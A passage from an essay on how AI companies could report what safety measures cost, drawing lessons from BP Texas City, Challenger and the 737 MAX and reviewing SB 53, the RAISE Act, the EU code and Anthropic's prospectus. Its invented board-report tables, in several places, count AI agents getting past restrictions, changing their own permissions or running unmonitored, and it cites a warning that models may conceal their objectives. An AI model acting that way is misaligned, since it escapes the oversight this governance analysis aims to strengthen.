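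Some of this reached senior executives. A presentation to BP's refining leaders in September 2004 classed Texas City as high risk, and in February 2005 two vice presidents heard about the budget cuts, the overdue safety tasks and three deaths the year before. BP's safety vice president for refining later said that executives had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. The injury rate left out the danger, and its improvement gave executives a reason to discount the warnings they received.

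BP's chief executive and board had an incomplete picture of refinery safety. The staff who compiled the 2004 report for the chief executive wrote of "real advancements" in safety but left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP funded and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired, found that staff combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, so the figures that formally reached the head of refining no longer showed how each refinery was doing.

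The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired safety, while Baker's panel said it lacked the information to judge whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money. Both findings can be true, because an executive can order a 25 percent cut without knowing which repairs it will prevent. BP agreed that the accident was preventable but told the Oil & Gas Journal (*Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*) that it did not understand the basis for some of the board's preliminary comments.

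Frequent changes of management made the problem worse, because the refinery had nine managers in about ten years and few stayed long enough to see the results of a cut. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion reported that managers found it more acceptable to save money on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch." Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever."

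### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest estimate, NASA could expect to lose about one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

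The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record did little to settle the disagreement, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent. Challenger's loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence against the managers' estimate, under which the chance of losing any shuttle in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about one for every 68 missions.

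Engineers also disagreed with one another. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of the shuttle's main engines failing at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. A board that asks for "the engineers' estimate" could receive any of these, so it should see the range and who gave each figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' optimism. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA funded, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The inquiry's evidence about the launch supports the second explanation. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the top managers did not know that the booster project's manager had imposed a formal restriction on launches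 after O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. They also did not know that Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's management reversed that advice the night before the launch, although its engineers still objected.

NASA's reporting rules made such gaps likely. The commission's *The Silent Safety Program* describes how, in 1983, NASA stopped requiring project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's manager. The safety director who proposed the change later said it was meant to streamline reporting now that the shuttle was in regular operation. The O-rings in these joints were damaged or leaked on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the 25th. NASA had the data, but nobody analysed the trend.

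Managers also treated a warning as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed. An AI company would make the same mistake if one of its agents got around a restriction without doing damage and executives took this as proof that their safeguards had a margin of safety.

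### The 737 MAX: training as a cost to avoid

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, although every plane had two.

Pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Airlines save money if pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes training without a simulator as a design objective for the plane. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator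 sessions. The committee also describes a plan within Boeing to downplay MCAS, because regulators might have required more training if they regarded it as an important new system.

The saving was therefore expressed in money, which any executive could understand, while the risk was expressed as a reaction time. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. Regulators usually assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the result, according to the committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing changed neither the plane nor the training to deal with slow reactions.

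The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. The committee also found that the chief engineer of the MAX project had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. It is less certain what Boeing's directors knew. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholders' lawsuit to proceed, partly because the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for receiving safety reports.

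Unlike BP, Boeing made this saving without cutting a safety budget. It avoided the training before anyone had to pay for it, so a report on safety spending would have shown no change. An AI company could similarly avoid extra tests by designing a product to stay just below the threshold that triggers them. Its board needs to know which requirements the company has avoided, as well as which it has waived.

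### The oil and chemical industry's four tiers

After Texas City, both the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel called for better safety indicators. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, published a standard set of indicators as Recommended Practice 754. The indicators are in four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. The last column below lists possible equivalents for an AI company.

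| Tier | What an oil or chemical company counts | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Leaks with serious results, such as a death, an evacuation or a very large release | A model causes or enables serious harm outside the company |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser results | A model causes limited harm that people can reverse |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits | One safeguard fails and another prevents the harm |
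| 4 | The condition of the safety programme, such as overdue inspections and repairs | Overdue tests, unfixed flaws, unmonitored agents |

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, so companies can publish their rates and outsiders can compare them. API expresses these rates as events per 200,000 hours worked. Each plant chooses its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, which are mainly for internal use.

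The lower tiers would have given BP plenty of warning. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups in the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. Each could have counted as a Tier 3 event, but operators did not report them and managers did not review the computer records. The 79 percent completion rate for safety tasks belongs in Tier 4.

Adapting the tiers to AI would be difficult. API can set thresholds in kilograms for each type of chemical, but the seriousness of a jailbreak has no comparable unit. The approach also assumes that small failures help predict large ones, which is true only if they share causes. BP could learn almost nothing about explosions from counting falls from ladders. Similarly, counting rude answers would do little to help an AI company judge whether its agents might break into another company's computers, but counting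 the times agents got around restrictions would help a lot.

### A one-page report for an AI company's board

The following two tables would fit on a single page. All the figures are invented. In the first table, the previous quarter's figures are in brackets.

| Precaution | Cost this quarter | Risk it addresses | Condition this quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard classifiers | $40 million ($41 million) | Customers get help with weapons or cyberattacks | Testers succeeded in 2 of 500 attempts (3 of 500) |
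| Monitoring of the company's own AI agents | $25 million ($33 million) | Agents break into systems or exceed their instructions | 88% of tasks monitored (96%) |
| Tests before release | $12 million ($12 million) | A new model has dangerous abilities that nobody noticed | 17 of 20 planned tests finished (20 of 20) |
| Security for model files | $18 million ($18 million) | Thieves copy a model and remove its safeguards | 4 serious flaws open for over 30 days (1) |
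| Total | $95 million ($104 million) | | |

| Warning sign | Last quarter | This quarter | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful incidents outside the company | 0 | 0 | None |
| Overdue safety work | 6 of 60 tasks | 14 of 70 tasks | Oldest is 110 days late: a fix to stop agents from changing their own permissions |
| Exceptions granted or requirements avoided | 2 | 5 | Head of research approved all five; three let agents run unmonitored |
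| Near misses | 9 | 17 | In 11, an agent got past one restriction and a second one stopped it |
| Dissent from safety staff | None | 2 of 7 reviewers | Opposed releasing the new model with three tests unfinished; statement attached |

Decision for the board: restore $8 million a quarter for monitoring, or accept in writing that 12 percent of agents' tasks go unmonitored.

The company saved $9 million this quarter, $8 million of it by spending less on monitoring. The share of tasks that nobody monitors tripled from 4 to 12 percent, and overdue work doubled from 10 to 20 percent of tasks. Classifier failures fell from three to two, which is too small a change to mean anything. An executive who looked only at the total cost and the number of harmful incidents would call this a good quarter, because spending fell and nobody outside the company came to harm.

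A company that looks harder for near misses will find more of them. Here, the count rose from 9 to 17 while the company monitored less, so better detection is unlikely to explain the rise. If unmonitored tasks went wrong as often as monitored ones, there were probably about two more near misses that nobody saw. Chance could also explain the rise, but it would produce one this large only about 5 percent of the time if the near misses were unrelated.

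The report doesn't estimate the probability of an accident, but directors can work out the break-even point. Restoring the monitoring would cost $32 million a year, so it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.32 percentage points. A company that followed Britain's gross disproportion test would restore it even if the benefit were somewhat less than the cost. Prevention and appraisal costs belong in a yearly report alongside failure costs, because failure costs rise only after something has gone wrong.

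A single page can also hide the worst cases. An average of 88 percent could mean that every team leaves a few tasks unmonitored or that one large team monitors nothing, so the page should list any team far below the average. Directors also need the dissenters' own statement. If the report recorded only that the reviewers had approved the release by five votes to two, directors wouldn't learn that the two dissenters objected because tests were unfinished.

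### Tying bonuses to safety figures

BP's bonus plan at Texas City based 50 percent of the score on cost measures and 10 percent on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure. If pay rose in proportion to the scores, a manager who improved the cost score by a fifth could lose the whole safety portion and still receive the same bonus.

BP had also stopped counting completed safety tasks in the bonus formula in 2003. The refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since then, which suggests that bonuses can make managers pay attention to a leading indicator. But bonuses also give people a reason to hide bad news. The refinery's 2005 safety plan acknowledged that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences," and a BP team that investigated a fire in 2004 concluded that incentives there might encourage people to hide mistakes.

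Reports of near misses and dissent should therefore never affect anyone's pay, because the easiest way to reduce them is to keep quiet. Overdue work is a safer basis for a bonus, especially if an auditor checks a sample of the finished tasks. A manager can still do the easy tasks first. In the model report, finishing the ten easiest of the 14 overdue tasks would cut the overdue share from 20 to 6 percent but could still leave agents able to change their own permissions.

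A company could also hold back part of each bonus for five years, so that a manager who cut spending would still lose money if an accident happened under the next manager. But at the 4 percent yearly risk in the maintenance example, 82 percent of those managers would still collect the full amount, and some of the others would lose money because of a successor's mistakes.

### Reports that bypass the people who own the budget

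Warnings often have to pass through people whose main job is to control costs or keep to a schedule. BP's safety figures went from the refinery to the refining vice president's staff, and then to the refining business, before anyone compiled a report for the chief executive. At NASA's Marshall center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the executive in charge of developing shuttle hardware. Marshall's shuttle projects manager, Stanley Reinartz, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he himself had decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns about the cold to higher management.

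A warning can be lost this way without anyone lying. The commission concluded that NASA's head of space flight had been misled about the O-rings, but not intentionally. If a list of problems passes through three managers, and each leaves out the half they consider least important, directors will hear about one problem in eight.

An AI company can reduce this risk by having its head of safety send the quarterly page directly to the board. The executives who control the budget could add a reply but not edit the page. The head of safety should also meet the directors regularly without those executives present. Directors need enough knowledge to ask good questions, which is one reason the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in preventing such accidents.

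Safety staff can win a larger budget with a frightening report, so directors should sometimes get a second opinion from outside evaluators or a confidential survey of employees. But good information doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2005 the consultants at Texas City, who had surveyed 1,080 employees, reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." The refinery's managers accepted the findings, and the explosion came two months later. The model report therefore includes a request for a written decision, so that directors who choose to leave agents unmonitored have to sign their names to that choice.

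## What regulators and investors are told

Regulators and investors get only what the law makes a company disclose and whatever else it chooses to publish, while its directors can ask for any figure they want. AI companies now have to report a good deal about the dangers of their models and the safeguards they use, but almost nothing about what the safeguards cost.

### Duties in California, New York and Europe

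California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. With each new model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

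None of these documents has to include a cost. The only cost analysis the law calls for is for a proposed public computing cluster. The yearly review by California's technology department is limited to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, so a survey of companies' compliance spending would be outside its scope.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes many of the same duties. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Negotiators dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

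The New York law will produce one exact cost figure, because the state will divide the expense of administering the law among large developers. The law also lets the new oversight office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to ask what safeguards cost, although companies might object that the law's examples concern incidents and safety plans, not money.

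The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring information about cost. Following the code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced on the same site, a company's board must oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and sets no minimum share of resources.

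A company that signs the code must also report on the resources it gave its internal and external evaluators. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It could show that testers had too few chips, but not the total cost of safety work. The AI Office can also request records of key risk management decisions. These plausibly include a board's decision on the safety budget, so European officials may be able to obtain figures that no company has to publish.

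| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act itself |
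| Cost of safety work | Not required | Not required | Resources given to evaluators, but no total |

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The news site Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

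Anthropic had privately circulated a different draft, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Federal law can override California's reporting duties, so a federal bill could reduce or increase what companies have to report.

### Anthropic's prospectus

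Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about any important risk to the value of those shares. Anthropic filed a prospectus of roughly 300 pages on October 26, 2026, and about 94 of those pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also warns that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives. A catastrophic accident, it adds, may be more than the whole insurance industry can cover. Investors who read these warnings learn that a safety failure could be enormously expensive, but not how much Anthropic spends to prevent one.

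Other warnings concern how caution could hurt the business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic expects its position on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Its dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example of lost business. Anthropic refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models. Nolan adds that the company expects some other customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

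These warnings describe a cost but don't give an amount. An investor could reasonably want to know how much revenue came from federal agencies before the dispute, and how many customers have since delayed a contract. Even with those figures, people would disagree about whether the loss counts as a cost of safety. Refusing to help with surveillance is an ethical choice about who uses a model, and a company could make that choice with no concern about accidents.

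Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic plays down both the danger and "their willingness to pay real costs for safety". By this account, the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. It will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

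Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different impression the same month in a public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed measures from the past year that he said were "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz's summary of the list includes support for SB 53, aggressive biology filters, the delay of the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

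The two accounts may differ because a chief executive answering a safety advocate has a reason to emphasise sacrifices, while a company selling shares has a reason to emphasise profits. But the prospectus could also be the more accurate account. Among other things, Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. A company that does this may really be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Neither account gives investors what they would need to judge which is more accurate, such as the revenue lost to each safety measure or the conditions under which Anthropic would hold back its next model.

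### Whether the cost matters to investors

Analysts expect safety to affect Anthropic's earnings. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit how the company makes money from its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value its shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

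Safety can also be a commercial advantage. Morningstar describes it as central to Anthropic's brand. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If that is right, some safety spending earns back its cost, and reporting only the gross cost would understate what safety contributes to the company's profits.

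Whether an investor should care about the cost depends on its size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some expenses, at 11 percent, which gives a profit of about $1.85 billion. If 40 percent of the company's computing spending served customers, as assumed earlier, a 1 percent overhead for classifiers would cost $40 million, or about 2 percent of that profit. Returning to the old overhead of 23.7 percent would take about half of it. The present overhead therefore matters little to an investor, but an investor would want to know if it were likely to return to its old level.

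Regulation S-K, the main set of US securities disclosure rules, has long required some companies to report how complying with government regulation materially affects their spending, earnings and competitive position. They must also estimate their spending on pollution control equipment. An AI company would therefore have to report the cost of complying with a safety law if that cost were large enough to matter, but the estimates for New York's law suggest that it is tiny relative to the size of these companies. The rule does not cover voluntary spending, which makes up most of what AI companies spend on safety.

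Investors will have little say in running Anthropic, so their remaining protection is the price they pay for shares. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held through a company of its co-founders will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will elect most of the board. Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much or too little on safety can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the co-founders or the trust.

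### The Public Benefit Report and the other companies

Anthropic also reports each year on its public purpose. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a chapter for each of five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promises "an honest accounting of our work". The foreword's figures are for benefits, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people found with Claude. Elsewhere, Amodei writes that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator", which seems to conflict with Morningstar's view of the brand.

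A report on public benefit could easily include costs, and its claims about safety would be more informative and convincing if it said what the company gave up. But Anthropic would have trouble separating the amount it spends for public benefit from its commercial spending. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that its safety research has both public benefit and commercial value, and that the company therefore keeps the work inside the business instead of funding it through a charity.

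That announcement also includes a large commitment that could be wrongly counted as a safety cost. Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The stake would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Morningstar cites. Dario Amodei included it among the company's costly decisions. The fund may help workers who lose their jobs to AI or make large donations. Those may be excellent uses of money, but they don't make a model safer, and including them in the cost of safety would obscure how much classifiers and testing cost.

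OpenAI has also become a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to NYU Law's *2025 2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026). Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose, but the company doesn't have to publish the report or include costs in it. OpenAI's non-profit parent must also make public tax filings every year, which Anthropic does not have to do, as Willison (2026) notes. Those filings cover the non-profit's own finances, so they are a poor guide to what the business spends on safeguards. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit report. It has published audited accounts for many years, but they give a single total for research and development that doesn't separate out safety research at Google DeepMind.

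### What liability for false statements changes

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false figure for the cost of a bioweapons classifier might fall under the ban, because it could mislead people about how seriously the company manages the danger, but a false figure for refused homework questions probably wouldn't. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

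False statements to investors can cost much more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement that matters to the value of the shares. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a strong reason to ask how staff calculated a number. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

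Liability for misleading statements works best on specific claims. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "committed to safety" as too vague to mislead anyone, but a stated overhead of 1 percent can be shown to be false. Liability also does little to make companies disclose anything. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over silence alone under a central part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over half-truths. A company that publishes a badly defined figure, such as 6 percent of research computing used for safety, therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by publishing no figure. That risk makes published figures more reliable but discourages companies from volunteering them.

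### What outside evaluators and scorecards can check

Someone working inside a company can check costs that an outsider can't. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators and wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measurements. They could run the same tests on the helpful-only model and the finished product, or compare the computing power a safety team requested with what it received. But they could not verify lost sales or a hypothetical launch date much better than the company can.

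The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Evaluators who need the company's permission to access its systems arguably have some operational dependence, even if a charity pays their salaries. A contract that guaranteed their access for several years and let them say publicly when the company refused it would help. It would not solve the problem METR had in October, when it could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative.

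Scorecards cover more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic's C+ was the highest of the seven grades in the July 2025 edition. Such an index can show whether a company has published a safety framework or let outsiders test a model, and it puts some pressure on companies that haven't. It can't include overheads or budgets that nobody publishes. A company may also raise its grade by writing a better document, which costs less than building a better safeguard.

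### The argument for compulsory disclosure

Voluntary figures leave large gaps. The case for requiring companies to report what safety costs is that outsiders can't otherwise see the cost, that it is relevant to outsiders' decisions, that someone can verify it, and that publishing it would improve what companies do.

Outsiders mostly can't see the cost of safety. They can count refused requests and time slow answers, but only the company knows how much extra computing its safety measures use or how its model performed before safety training. Companies can argue that some of this is a trade secret, since a rival who knew how a laboratory divided its chips could guess what it planned to build. That is a fair reason to withhold a detailed list of projects, but not a rough percentage, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published percentages voluntarily. SB 53 already has a workable rule for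 secrets. A company may remove them from its published documents if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keeps the full version for five years.

A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard needs to know its cost even when it is small, because a low cost is a good reason to require it. An investor, however, can ignore an overhead that takes 2 percent of profit. Cost figures can also help attackers. If a company reported that it spent $30 million on screening questions about biology and $1 million on chemistry, anyone planning an attack would know to try chemistry first. This is a convincing reason not to publish costs for each type of threat, but a total for all classifiers would help an attacker very little. The EU's arrangement, in which officials get a full report and everyone else gets a summary, would address most of the concern.

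Auditors can verify computing power and test scores, but not lost sales. A law could therefore concentrate on whatever is easy to audit, and companies could hire people to fill in forms instead of people to find flaws. BP completed most of the safety tasks at its refinery, and the refinery still exploded. Requiring only a short list of figures that companies already track would limit the paperwork, especially if auditors recalculated a few of them instead of checking that the form was complete.

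There is some evidence that publication improves conduct. Since 2010, US law has required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety violations in their financial reports, even though the government already published the same records elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines the rule didn't cover. Violations and injuries fell at the covered mines, and so did output per worker. Putting the information in front of investors seems to have made the mines safer.

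The mines reported violations, though, and everyone agrees that fewer violations are better. People don't agree on whether the cost of safety should be low, as investors may want, or high, as campaigners may want. Publishing it could therefore start a competition to report either lower or higher costs, as these invented results illustrate.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
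| Computing overhead of safeguards | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Successful attacks by testers, out of 500 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Readers need both rows to tell that C is doing best. A ranking that favored low use of computing power for safety would put A level with C, although A's safeguards fail 20 times as often. B would come first if high use were favored, although C gets the same protection with a sixth of the computing power. A law that required the first row without the second would probably do more harm than good, because A could improve its position by weakening its safeguards further and B by wasting more computing power.

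A company could also make safety look inexpensive to investors and expensive to legislators. It could tell investors that its classifiers add 1 percent to the cost of computing, then tell legislators that it spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety, counting every project that makes its models more reliable. Both statements might be true. If the law made the company give both audiences the same figure under the same definition, it would have less reason to distort that figure, because inflating it would worry investors and understating it would invite questions from regulators. This check would be weaker for a company like Anthropic, whose investors may see a large safety budget as a reason to invest.

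## How to state a trade-off honestly to the public

Most people learn what AI safety costs from a company's announcement or a news story and can't ask a follow-up question, so the statement has to include whatever they need to interpret the number. Medical researchers have tested ways of doing this for decades, because patients also have to weigh benefits against harms that only specialists can measure.

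### Counts instead of percentages

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk was about 1 in 7,000 for women on older pills and 2 in 7,000 for women on the newer ones. Many women stopped taking the pill. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. "Doubled" describes the relative change in risk but leaves out the starting level. The absolute risks, 1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000, would probably have frightened far fewer women.

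Gigerenzer also found that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group. He told 160 gynaecologists that 1 percent of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90 percent of cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. Only 21 percent chose the best answer, about 1 in 10, when asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts, 87 percent did. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, but so do 89 of the 990 healthy women. For the same reason, most requests that an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless.

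Percentages are better than vague words. *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten randomised trials of drug leaflets, found that people overestimate the chance of a side effect when a leaflet describes it in words such as "common". If a company says its safeguards "rarely" interfere, customers have to guess whether that means one request in 50 or one in 50,000.

### The drug facts box

The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares what happened to people who took a drug with what happened to people who didn't. In 2009 they and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of it. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs. Some also got facts boxes, while the others got the small print that normally comes with such advertisements.

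In the trial of heartburn drugs in 231 people, 68 percent of those with the boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31 percent of those without. In the trial of drugs to prevent heart disease in 219 people, 72 percent of those with the boxes could say how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9 percent of those without. Most of the people without boxes overestimated the benefit, and 65 percent did so by a factor of ten or more.

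The comparison column matters as much as the numbers because, without it, a leaflet reporting that 5 percent of patients had headaches doesn't show how many would have had them anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested facts boxes against standard leaflets for this reason and found that people understood side effects better with the boxes. A good box can also be unflattering to the drug. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab that reports no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, alongside the rate of brain swelling or bleeding.

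### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may worry that giving a range makes them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust. They had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming, which gave a number alone, with a range, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

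Across four experiments, giving a range with a number slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered both kinds of trust more. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers also didn't notice that the number was uncertain. In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent about equally with and without a range of 3.7 to 4.1.

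*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same when it tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found that the result also held for forecasts, which is useful because many safety cost figures are forecasts.

These experiments mostly concerned official statistics, and a company describing its own product may get less benefit of the doubt. Gallup (2026) reports that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI. But van der Bles and colleagues also tested migration figures. People who disliked immigration trusted those figures less, but adding a range didn't reduce their trust further, which is mildly encouraging for an AI company with a sceptical audience.

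*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) gives more general advice. Its rules, as listed in Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy*, are to inform and not persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate against misinformation. The first rule is hardest for an AI company, which wants to sell its product, and for a safety campaigner, who wants the company to spend more. Both can still argue for what they want, provided they give figures that someone who disagrees could also use.

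### Rewriting a typical announcement

Suppose a company announces, "Our new safeguards halve false refusals." The claim would be true whether refusals of harmless requests fell from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 or from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. In the second case, a customer who makes 20 requests a day would see one fewer refusal about every 50 days.

Suppose further that the company ran both versions on the same 50,000 harmless requests. The old safeguards refused 100 and the new ones refused 50. A fair announcement could read:

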